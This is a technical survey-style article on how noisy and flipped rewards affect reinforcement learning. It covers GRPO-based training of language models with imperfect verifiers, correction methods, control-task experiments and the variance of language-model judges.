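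False negatives cause this late slowdown. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² when rewards are clean or the verifier makes only false positives, but any false negatives slow the decay to 1/t. When the model is nearly always right and the verifier never rejects a right answer, almost every reward is 1, so the standard deviation is tiny and GRPO's division by it magnifies the effect of the rare failure. False negatives keep the standard deviation from shrinking, which removes this magnification.

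The analysis assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, that steps are small enough for clipping not to matter, and that each prompt has its own adjustable preferences. The last assumption fails in a real network, where one update changes the answers to every prompt. The equation still holds if the error rates drift during training, but it then gives only the current direction of change, not the end point.

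*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the prediction with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. The experiments injected false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and varied the number of answers sampled per prompt. The gap in accuracy persisted even with far more computation. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because sampling more answers averages out random noise but does not remove the factor J. According to the equation, closing the gap takes more training steps.

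### Corrections built for GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the surrogate reward has no effect in standard GRPO. Subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the rescaling, so the corrected rewards produce exactly the same advantages as the flipped ones. For Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, they use the surrogate unchanged. For GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the clean standard deviation instead. To estimate the clean variance, they compute the variance of the surrogates within the group and subtract the part expected from flips. With flip rates of 0.2 and 0.3 and a model that is right half the time, the surrogates have a variance of 0.99 and the flips account for 0.74, which leaves the clean value of 0.25.

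That works in large groups, but El Mansouri and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt. If the verifier rewards four of the five at these error rates, the estimated variance is −0.08. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive floor, and the size of the update depends on the floor chosen. The estimate also assumes that flips within a group are independent, and Xin finds this assumption throughout the theories and corrections of this kind. Errors shared by the whole group reduce the spread of its rewards, so the formula subtracts too much.

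To test the correction under ideal conditions, El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards themselves at known rates. They trained small models on GSM8K for ten epochs, without clipping and with a mild penalty for moving away from the starting model. The results for Dr. GRPO, in percent of test problems solved, were:

| False positive rate, false negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
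|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

When three larger models trained on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, are included, the losses without correction ranged from 0.2 points to 30.7 points (the table's last row). The correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons.

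The reason is harder to identify. Any correction to a reward with only two observed values can only shift and rescale it, and Dr. GRPO's group average removes the shift. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction therefore only multiplies the reward part of the gradient by 1/J. The AdamW optimizer used in these runs largely cancels constant factors, but the correction can still change the balance between the reward and the penalty, since multiplying the reward by 1/J has the same effect as weakening the penalty by multiplying it by J.

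El Mansouri and colleagues also differ from Rad and colleagues over that penalty. They prove that with the penalty, flips lower the accuracy at which training settles, however long it runs. But at the penalty weight in their experiments, 0.01, the shortfall under their formula is below one part in a million, even at J = 0.1. The measured losses must therefore come mostly from something else, probably the fixed length of training.

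Some of the differences may be chance, as each configuration ran with one fixed random seed. By the paper's own algebra, using the surrogates without the adjusted standard deviation should change nothing in GRPO, yet with one reward model it lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.8 percent. El Mansouri and colleagues read this as a sign that both parts of the correction are necessary. It seems more likely to show how much two equivalent runs can differ, and the gap of nearly 4 points is larger than several of the reported gains. On Llama-3.2-1B with light flips, the corrected runs also beat the clean-reward run by about 5 points, which removing noise can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser.

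The lack of clipping also matters. In a short 50-step ablation on Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary clipping raised the uncorrected runs by about 6 points, roughly as much as the correction raised the unclipped ones. Using both did better than using either alone. Gupta and Joshi therefore suggest that part of the losses came from the training set-up.

In a more realistic experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues used existing reward models with unknown error rates. To estimate the rates, they set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward models' mistakes. One model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 39 percent of the right ones. The correction added 2.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B with each of two reward models, and 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B. On programming problems, with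 a reward model that passed 53 percent of wrong programs, it added 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. Answers with altered numbers are probably easier to catch than a model's own plausible mistakes, so the reward models may have accepted a larger share of wrong answers during training.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction removes the bias from the observed reward, as the surrogate does. The forward correction reweights the terms of the gradient so that the average update has the same direction as the clean gradient, and it requires only the false negative rate.

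One error rate is enough to choose suitable weights. Give an accepted answer the weight ρ₋ and a rejected one ρ₋ − 1, which are 0.3 and −0.7 in the running example. A right answer then averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5. On average, training therefore leaves right answers alone and pushes wrong ones down with strength J. These weights never exceed 1 in magnitude, while the surrogates grow as 1/J.

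Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training across their mathematics models and benchmarks, and that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Uncorrected training could also reduce accuracy outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent. Some of the noise in those experiments depended on the answer's format, so random flips may not have caused the drop.

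### Finding the error rates

Training rewards alone do not determine the verifier's error rates. If a verifier accepts 45 percent of answers, the model may be right 45 percent of the time with a perfect verifier, or right half the time with a verifier that accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of right ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves more generally that the data available in training are usually not enough to detect accepted errors, so someone has to audit a sample of answers for correctness.

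Cai and colleagues automate part of the audit. Their main verifier is a rule-based checker, and a small language model rechecks the answers it rejects during training to keep the estimate of the false negative rate up to date. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that the rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers on a benchmark of 500 problems and accepted no wrong ones. The recheck can also make mistakes, since a language-model verifier in the same survey accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on that benchmark and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, for a J of 0.50.

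For rewards of 0 and 1, rough estimates of the error rates are good enough. A wrong value of ρ₊ only changes the shift, which the group average removes, and a wrong value of J only changes the size of the step. The calibration set of about 1,500 answers that El Mansouri and colleagues used is large enough to estimate J to within 18 to 24 percent of its value, with 95 percent confidence. Variation in the error rates between prompts is a more serious problem, because both they and Wang and colleagues use one set of rates for all prompts. On a prompt with a wrong answer key, J is negative, and dividing by a positive overall J pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer.

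## Reward noise in control tasks and games

Before turning to language models, researchers studied wrong rewards mainly in simulated control tasks and Atari games, where they could corrupt the rewards during training and then score the agent on the clean ones. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023. Agents in some experiments tolerated very large errors, but part of that tolerance had little to do with the algorithm's resistance to noise.

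### Flipped rewards in CartPole and Atari

Wang and colleagues tried their surrogate reward, which corrects for known flip rates, on two control tasks and seven Atari games. In one of the control tasks, CartPole, an agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. It earns +1 for every step, up to 200 steps. The experiment changed each +1 to −1 with probability ω. Four of the five algorithms tested were Q-learning and its relatives SARSA, DQN and dueling DQN, which are called value-based because they act on estimates of long-run value. The fifth, the cross-entropy method, tries out many policies and moves towards the ones that scored best. Their average scores were:

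| Algorithm | Flipped rewards, ω = 0.1 | Flipped rewards, ω = 0.3 | Flipped rewards, ω = 0.7 | Surrogate rewards, ω = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 170.0 | 134.9 | 56.6 | 177.6 |
| Cross-entropy method | 98.1 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 87.1 |
| SARSA | 165.2 | 144.4 | 12.6 | 151.4 |
| DQN | 187.2 | 173.4 | 17.2 | 185.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 187.8 | 168.6 | 11.8 | 195.2 |

The value-based agents did fairly well at ω = 0.3 and very poorly at ω = 0.7. The average reward per step is 1 − 2ω, which is 0.4 at ω = 0.3 and −0.4 at ω = 0.7. When ω is below one half, an agent gets more reward by keeping the pole up. Above one half, the average is negative, so an agent does best by dropping the pole quickly. Dueling DQN's score of 11.8 suggests that it learned to do this. The surrogate reward brings the average back to +1 per step, and the scores recover.

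Surrogates built from estimated flip rates did about as well at ω = 0.7. This is odd, because the estimates rely on a majority vote, which should give the wrong true reward, −1, at that flip rate. The implementation presumably used additional information.

Wang and colleagues trained PPO on Atari games whose rewards are mostly 0 or 1. Raising the noise rate ω from 0.1 to 0.3 cut PPO's average score from 1,835 to 538 in Alien and from 849 to 409 in Seaquest. Surrogate rewards based on the true flip rates raised scores across five games by an average of 70 percent at ω = 0.1 and 120 percent at ω = 0.3. The comparison leaves out PPO's scores on clean rewards in these games, so it shows how much the correction helped but not how much the noise had lowered scores.

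Flips between 0 and 1 add ω to the average reward of every frame in which nothing happens. This constant shift doesn't affect the average update when each output gets one reward. In a game, however, an agent that survives longer collects more of it, so the flips reward staying alive whether or not the agent scores any points.

Light noise sometimes did no visible harm. At ω = 0.1, dueling DQN scored slightly higher on the flipped rewards than on the surrogates (187.8 against 181.4). PPO also did so in Alien. In some CartPole runs, agents trained on surrogates learned faster than agents trained on clean rewards. Wang and colleagues conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more. However, they averaged most scores over only three runs, so chance could explain the smaller gaps.

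### Additive noise and learned reward estimates

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted rewards in three ways. They added zero-mean Gaussian noise at every step, replaced some rewards with a random number between −1 and 1, or set some rewards to zero. PPO then learned four robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a million steps per run and ten random seeds per setting. Its average scores were:

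| Task | Clean rewards | Gaussian noise, s.d. 0.1 | Gaussian noise, s.d. 0.4 | 10% replaced at random | 90% set to zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | 977 | −131 | 293 | 1,239 | −272 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 1,690 | 844 | 1,580 | 1,024 | 17 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 1,412 | 400 | 720 | 680 | 2 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −17.3 | −29.1 | −21.7 | −15.6 | −43.1 |

Judging from the mean squared errors that Romoff and colleagues report for zeroed rewards, the typical reward was about 0.06 per step in HalfCheetah and 0.14 in Hopper. In HalfCheetah, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore exceeded the typical reward, yet PPO kept three quarters of its lead over a random policy. At 0.4, nearly seven times the typical reward, it kept less than a tenth. Zero-mean noise raises the number of samples needed for learning, and every run had the same million steps.

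Setting 90 percent of rewards to zero cuts the average reward by 90 percent, while replacing 10 percent of rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1 cuts it by only 10 percent. Yet in HalfCheetah, random replacement did far more damage. A random number in that range is usually much larger than a reward of 0.06, whereas zeroing a reward causes an error no larger than the reward itself. Hopper's rewards are bigger, and there zeroing was worse. Reacher doesn't fit this explanation, since its rewards were the largest of the four tasks and random replacement still hurt it more.

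With 60 percent of rewards zeroed, PPO scored 1,613 on HalfCheetah, which is above its score with clean rewards. This is probably due to chance. On Hopper, PPO scored 1,420 with Gaussian noise of 0.3 and 1,171 with 0.2, so results from ten seeds can evidently still vary by a few hundred points. With 95 percent of rewards zeroed, PPO's score on HalfCheetah fell to 98.

Romoff and colleagues used A2C on Atari, a policy-gradient method that, like PPO, relies on a value network. In Breakout, A2C's average score fell from 252 with clean rewards to 223 with noise of 0.1 and to 7 with noise of 0.4. Zeroing half the rewards also lowered it to 223.

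They trained a second network to predict the reward from the agent's state, and used its prediction in place of the observed reward when training the value network. Because the prediction draws on many similar states, much of the noise cancels. In Breakout with noise of 0.4, the score rose from 7 to 210. With clean rewards, the method scored about 8 percent below the best baseline on average.

A learned average cannot remove bias. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this averaging in CartPole, replacing each reward with a sample mean. At ω = 0.7, four of the five algorithms scored between 13 and 16 because the estimated mean was negative. Combining the averaging with the surrogate raised those four scores to between 79 and 196. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) later compared both methods with a critic that models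 the whole distribution of rewards, and the new critic reached higher clean rewards than either. The paper's tests included MuJoCo tasks, with 50 seeds per method for flips between reward levels and 20 for continuous noise.

These experiments don't show whether value-based or policy-gradient agents tolerate noise better. The closest comparison is on Pendulum, the other control task that Wang and colleagues used, where a perfect score is close to zero. At ω = 0.3, the policy-gradient method DDPG scored −1.23 on uncorrected rewards and the value-based method NAF scored −4.52. But the noise differed, with errors moving each reward level to one other level for DDPG and scattering it across all the levels for NAF.

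### Noise added on purpose

An agent that has found a mediocre strategy often stays with it because it rarely samples anything better. Random rewards can make it leave that strategy, and some algorithms add them deliberately. Methods based on randomized value functions fit the agent's estimates to randomly perturbed data, so that it keeps trying actions whose value is still uncertain. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a cruder approach that adds random bonuses at irregular moments.

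*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea for current algorithms. The method adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to every reward and steadily shrinks the noise to zero. Results were consistently good when the noise reached zero after 30 percent of training. The paper tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also trains a policy alongside value networks. Each task had a dense version, with informative rewards throughout, and a sparse version, with a reward only for reaching the goal. When a robot hand had to manipulate a block, adding noise raised PPO's score from 0 to 60 with sparse rewards and from 65 to 82 with dense ones.

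In MountainCar, a simpler task, reward noise helps SAC explore. A car in a valley gets +1 for reaching the right-hand peak and a small penalty for using its engine. Without the noise, SAC soon learns to sit still to avoid the penalty. With noisy rewards, it moves around more, finds the peak and learns to drive there.

This seems to contradict the earlier result that Gaussian noise ruined PPO on simulated robots. The most obvious difference is that the noise Ma and colleagues add disappears, so the agent finishes training on clean rewards, while the noise in the 2018 experiments lasted to the end. Ma and colleagues also warn that too much noise can misdirect the agent, and that their method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or tasks extremely long.

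The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. It shows that one training step on noisy targets makes a network's outputs more varied without changing their expected mean, and concludes that the agent's paths through the environment must be more varied too. That does not follow automatically, because the result concerns a fixed set of inputs, and the inputs an agent meets depend on its own actions. The argument for policy-gradient agents also relies on the value network, which GRPO doesn't have.

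When a run with noisy rewards outperforms one with clean rewards, the clean run may have explored too little, so the result is not evidence that the algorithm can filter out the noise.

### Learning from the data without the reward

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed record of past behaviour and never tries new actions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced all the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms.

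Many agents did well even when trained on wrong rewards. In one Hopper dataset, the one-legged robot stayed upright for an average of 457 steps. When trained on the true rewards with the ATAC algorithm, it stayed up for 808 steps, and when trained on zeros, random numbers or reversed rewards, it stayed up for about 1,000, the full length of an episode.

The explanation lies in the data and in the pessimism of offline algorithms, which favor actions that keep them within the data because they cannot test anything outside it. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues also removed the falls from the data with wrong rewards. Staying within the data therefore means staying upright, and longer recordings generally earned higher true rewards.

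The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, and agents trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that copied the recorded behaviour. Agents also needed true rewards on datasets that mixed many policies, because many behaviours stayed within the data and most of them were poor. The algorithm also matters, since on one Walker2d dataset CQL kept the robot walking for 991 steps with true rewards but only 87 with random ones.

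Li and colleagues recommend training agents on every offline benchmark with wrong rewards as well as true ones, to see how much of the score the data alone can produce. Their results do not extend to agents that learn by interacting with the environment, because these agents will move into unfamiliar states whenever a wrong reward favors them.

### What carries over to language models

The distinction between noise and bias also applies to language-model training. Averaging let the Breakout agent learn despite zero-mean noise, but it did not help the CartPole agents whose rewards had the wrong sign. The amounts of noise that these agents tolerated do not carry over, because language-model training differs in relevant ways.

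Agents in control tasks usually get a reward at every step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that a language model trained on verifiable rewards gets a single reward at the end of a long answer, shared by all its tokens. With a single reward, noise cannot pile up over thousands of steps, and a constant shift cannot reward the model for writing more. But if that reward is wrong, the model gets no correct feedback on that answer. GRPO also has no value network to smooth out the error using similar situations.

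Control agents also get far more practice at the same task than language models do. Wang and colleagues trained PPO for 50 million steps on most of their Atari games, while the language models that El Mansouri and colleagues trained on flipped rewards got only 50 attempts at each prompt. Learning from one prompt helps with others, which partly compensates, but reward errors tied to a particular prompt have little chance to average out.

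Language models also differ from control agents in their starting point. Control agents usually begin with a random policy, so their final abilities come from the rewards. A pretrained language model can already solve many of the problems before reward training. If its score holds up under heavy noise, it may just have kept those abilities, much as the Hopper agent drew on its recordings. It is therefore worth applying to language models the check that Li and colleagues propose for offline learning, which is to train the same model on rewards that contain no information and measure how much of the gain remains.

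## Randomly flipped rewards in training language models

Several teams have trained language models on randomly flipped rewards and then scored the models on clean rewards. Many of these models kept improving with 30 or 40 percent of the rewards flipped, as the theory of J predicts. But the drop in performance ranged from almost nothing to complete collapse. Much of this variation probably comes from whether the experimenters flipped rewards for single answers or whole groups, and from how long they trained the models.

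### The change of direction at J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. Unit tests gave the clean verdict on each program, and the experimenters then flipped that verdict independently for each program at chosen rates. They used GRPO with groups of eight programs, 10,239 training problems and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. After 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, the model solved these shares of 594 new problems at the first attempt, averaged over five runs:

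| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved when J was positive, stayed about where it started when J was zero, and got worse when J was negative. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the theory implies, since a J that small should move the model less than a third as strongly as a J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the worsening model may have written longer answers that ran into the length limit. The training software gives such answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

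At a J of 0.3, false positives lowered accuracy more than false negatives did, by 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 problems. Rad and colleagues connect this gap to their result on the late stage of training, but that result predicts that the run without false negatives would do better, and it did worse. Their law of motion explains the gap better. The starting model solved only about 13 percent of the problems, so rewards are rare with false negatives alone, and GRPO magnifies rare rewards when it divides by the standard deviation. On a prompt that the model gets right 13 percent of the time, the law implies learning 2.3 times as fast with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. In groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.25, because nearly three quarters of the groups with false negatives alone contain no reward. On prompts that the model usually solves, learning is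 faster with false positives alone.

Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, flipping rewards in one direction at a time at rates of 20 and 50 percent. The flips mostly delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, in which OLMo ended with worse performance when the checker rejected half of its right answers.

### Flipping all the answers to a question

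In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions using PPO, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each question, they reversed the rewards of all four sampled answers with probability p. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model started at 5 percent and peaked at 75.85 percent with clean rewards. With rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, which makes J 0.2, it still peaked at 72.02 percent. Training failed at 50 percent, where J is zero. On two harder tests, accuracy fluctuated so much that the run with 20 percent flips had a higher peak than the clean run.

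Most of this improvement did not need correct rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues never checked the answers and rewarded only stock phrases, such as "we know that". This run peaked at 70.21 percent before its answers grew too long to finish. They conclude that the model had learned to solve most of these problems before reward training. Checking the answers added about 5.6 points to this peak, and the run with 40 percent flips gained about a third of that over the stock-phrase run. The rise from 5 to 72 percent is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

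Tolerance also depended on the model. With 40 percent of rewards flipped, Qwen2.5-3B's final score was close to its score with clean rewards, although it learned more slowly than the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero on MATH-500 with only 30 percent flipped. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, as it also scored far below the Qwen models when trained on clean rewards.

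PPO's reference level may also have contributed. Suppose the model answers a hard question wrongly four times. All four answers get a reward of 1 if the experimenters flip the question, which happens 30% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The value network cannot predict the flip, so its best estimate is 0.3. The wrong answers therefore get an advantage of +0.7 when the question is flipped and −0.3 when it is not. These advantages average to zero, but nearly all the updates come from them when the model is rarely right. GRPO would make no update from such a question, because all four rewards are equal.

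Two other experiments suggest that Llama models are not generally fragile to flipped rewards. Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on programming problems and flipped the rewards for whole groups of answers. Its peak scores ranged from 64.3 to 67.8 percent at the flip rates they tried, compared with 65.8 percent with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards for single answers while training on MATH. With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4, Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6 percent, compared with 52.8 percent with clean rewards, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2 to 24.9 percent.

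### Whole groups against single answers

The most careful measurements come from the revised version of the paper by Plesner and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. Each time a problem came up in training, they inverted every test result for its whole group of 16 programs with probability p. The table gives the average reward on 90 validation problems, measured with the correct tests at two fixed points late in training. Before training, the model scored 48.7.

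| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Difference from clean training (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 89.0 | – |
| 5% | 3 | 88.2 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 88.5 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 87.6 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
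| 50% | 4 | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss stayed within 1 point up to 20 percent flips and was about 2 points at 30 percent. The intervals include losses of 3 or 4 points even at the low rates, so the data do not establish a safe level of noise. At 40 percent, the share of problems that the best checkpoints solved at the first attempt fell from 81.4 to 75.6 percent. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4 percent, so the model could still find the solutions but did so less reliably.

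The reason whole-group flips do so little damage is simple algebra. A flip turns each reward r into 1 − r and the group average r̄ into 1 − r̄, while the standard deviation σ stays the same. The new advantage of answer i is

$$A_i' = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\bar r)}{\sigma} = -A_i$$

so a flip reverses every advantage exactly. An answer with clean advantage A therefore averages (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A over many visits. At p = 0.3, the expected update is 0.4 times the clean one.

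Flipping each answer's reward separately can mix right and wrong answers in the group's ranking. In the dice example, where three of eight answers are right, a 10 percent flip rate leaves all eight rewards unchanged only 43 percent of the time. If one "6/11" answer has its reward flipped, it gets the same advantage as the right answers. Each answer's average reward is the same as with whole-group flips, but single flips also inflate GRPO's standard deviation on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When 5 percent of answers are right and p is 0.1, whole-group flips keep 80 percent of the average update, while single flips in a large group keep only 50 percent.

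Flipping rewards individually also creates updates where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, and the model learns nothing from them. Flipping each reward independently at a 10 percent rate gives 57 percent of such groups unequal rewards, which adds noise to training.

Plesner and colleagues compared four flip structures at a rate of 10 percent, on Qwen3 8B and on GLM4 9B, a model from another family. Some flips covered all three tests at once, and others hit each test separately. The scores are average rewards on the validation problems, times 100:

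| What was flipped together | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| Whole group, all tests | 89.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Whole group, one test | 89.3 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 |
| One answer, all tests | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| One answer, one test | 85.4 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 86.4 |

Flipping the rewards of single answers lowered the best scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flipping the rewards of all answers to a question lowered them by 0.5 to 1.4. The size of this difference is uncertain because each single-answer result comes from only one or two runs, but its direction is the same for both models. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they had instead expected single-answer flips to make rewards sparser and slow learning without much effect on the final score.

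The factor 1 − 2p is not always exact. Plesner and colleagues gave any response without a code block a penalty of −0.25 and never flipped it. A flip therefore doesn't reverse the advantages in a group that contains such a response, and training still rewards the model for writing a code block even at a 50 percent flip rate. This may be why the best scores at that rate averaged 59.9, well above the starting model's 48.7, although scores late in training were much lower. PPO-style clipping also breaks the proportionality once the policy has moved far enough from the one that produced the answers.

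If a verifier errs by passing every answer in a group, or by failing every answer, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Plesner and colleagues varied the false positive and false negative rates separately for whole groups. This sweep cannot show which error is worse, because swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages practically unchanged.

### How slower learning becomes a lower score

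If flips only slow learning, how much they reduce final accuracy depends on when training stops. For example, consider a prompt that the model initially answers correctly 13 percent of the time, under the law of motion from Rad and colleagues. If training stops when a model trained on clean rewards reaches 90 percent accuracy on this prompt, a model that learns half as fast because of flips reaches only 56 percent. If both runs last four times as long, they reach 99.7 and 98.3 percent, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to 1.4.

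This helps explain why the experiments disagree. Accuracy in the runs by Rad and colleagues was still rising when training stopped, and a J of 0.7 reduced the gain by over a quarter compared with clean rewards. In the main experiment by Lv and colleagues, accuracy levelled off within 150 steps. The clean Qwen3 8B runs by Plesner and colleagues reached their best score at step 209 on average, out of about 260, so the noisy runs had some time to catch up. With 30 percent flips, the expected update was 60 percent smaller, yet the late score was only 2 points lower.

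A penalty for leaving the starting model can make the loss permanent. The reward pushes the model away from its starting behaviour, and the penalty pulls it back. Flips weaken the push and leave the pull unchanged, so training settles closer to where it began. The recursion that El Mansouri and colleagues derived for GRPO settles at the accuracy a that satisfies

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \log\frac{a_0}{1-a_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}$$

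where a₀ is the starting accuracy, β the weight of the penalty and σ̃ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Suppose the model starts at 13 percent and the false positive and false negative rates are 0.2 and 0.3. Training then settles above 99.9 percent with a penalty weight of 0.1, at 97 percent with a weight of 0.2, and at 53 percent with a weight of 0.5. Clean rewards lead to almost 100 percent in all three cases, because σ̃ shrinks towards zero as the answers become uniformly right.

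Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion with a different equation. With a penalty, a J of zero leaves the model at its starting accuracy. A misleading verifier, which has a negative J, lowers the accuracy, but the penalty keeps it from falling all the way to zero.

The experiments provide little evidence of how much this matters in practice. Rad et al., Lv et al. and Plesner et al. all set the penalty to zero. El Mansouri et al. used a weight of 0.01, which was too small to cause a noticeable permanent loss, although even a small penalty could slow a short run.

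### Small models, easy tasks and few runs

The models in these experiments have at most about nine billion parameters, and most are Qwen models. Lv and colleagues expect larger Qwen models to tolerate flips at least as well because they reason better, but they didn't test any. The collapse they saw with Llama-3.1-8B shows that results from one model can fail to hold for another of similar size.

The tasks are mostly short problems with answers that are easy to check. Plesner and colleagues measured everything on the same 90 exercises, so a 1-point difference is less than one exercise, and their confidence intervals cover only the variation between training runs. They also used a variant of GRPO to train on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 54.0 percent to 60.0 percent with clean rewards, 60.4 percent with 5 percent of rewards flipped, and 60.3 percent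 with 30 percent flipped. Each setting had one run, and the whole gain from training was about 12 of the 198 questions, too few to detect a modest loss from flipped rewards.

Single runs can also make a low rate of flipped rewards look more harmful than a high one. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8 points on MATH at a low flip rate and only 0.2 at a much higher one.

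Errors also average out differently across the experiments. Plesner and colleagues' training returned to each of its 374 problems about 33 times, so the flips on a given problem could cancel. In the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plot, training covered at most 19,200 of 57,000 questions, so no question had to be repeated. Without repeats, errors could cancel only across different questions. Plesner and colleagues caution that their controlled runs do not model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

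## Repeated scores and shared errors of language-model judges

A random number generator produced the flips in those experiments. A language-model judge reads an answer before scoring it, and its error has two parts: scatter, which averages out when the judge scores the same answer repeatedly, and bias, which does not. With b for the bias and s² for the variance of the scatter, the mean squared error of an average of k scores is

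$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}$$

Suppose a correct answer to a dice question should score 1, but a judge's scores for it average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging 16 scores instead of using one reduces the typical error only from 0.32 to 0.30.

### How much the scores vary

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both parts. Twelve language models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's school-leaving exam. The variation in scores had these sources:

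| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation (points) | Shrinks with repeated scoring? | Cancels within a GRPO group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between prompts | 60.2% | 121 | – | – |
| A judge's overall severity | 16.7% | 64 | No | Yes |
| A judge's severity on one prompt | 1.0% | 16 | No | Yes |
| A judge's reaction to one essay | 14.3% | 59 | No | No |
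| Repeated runs | 7.8% | 43 | Yes | No |

Scatter is the smallest error here apart from severity on single prompts. In Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

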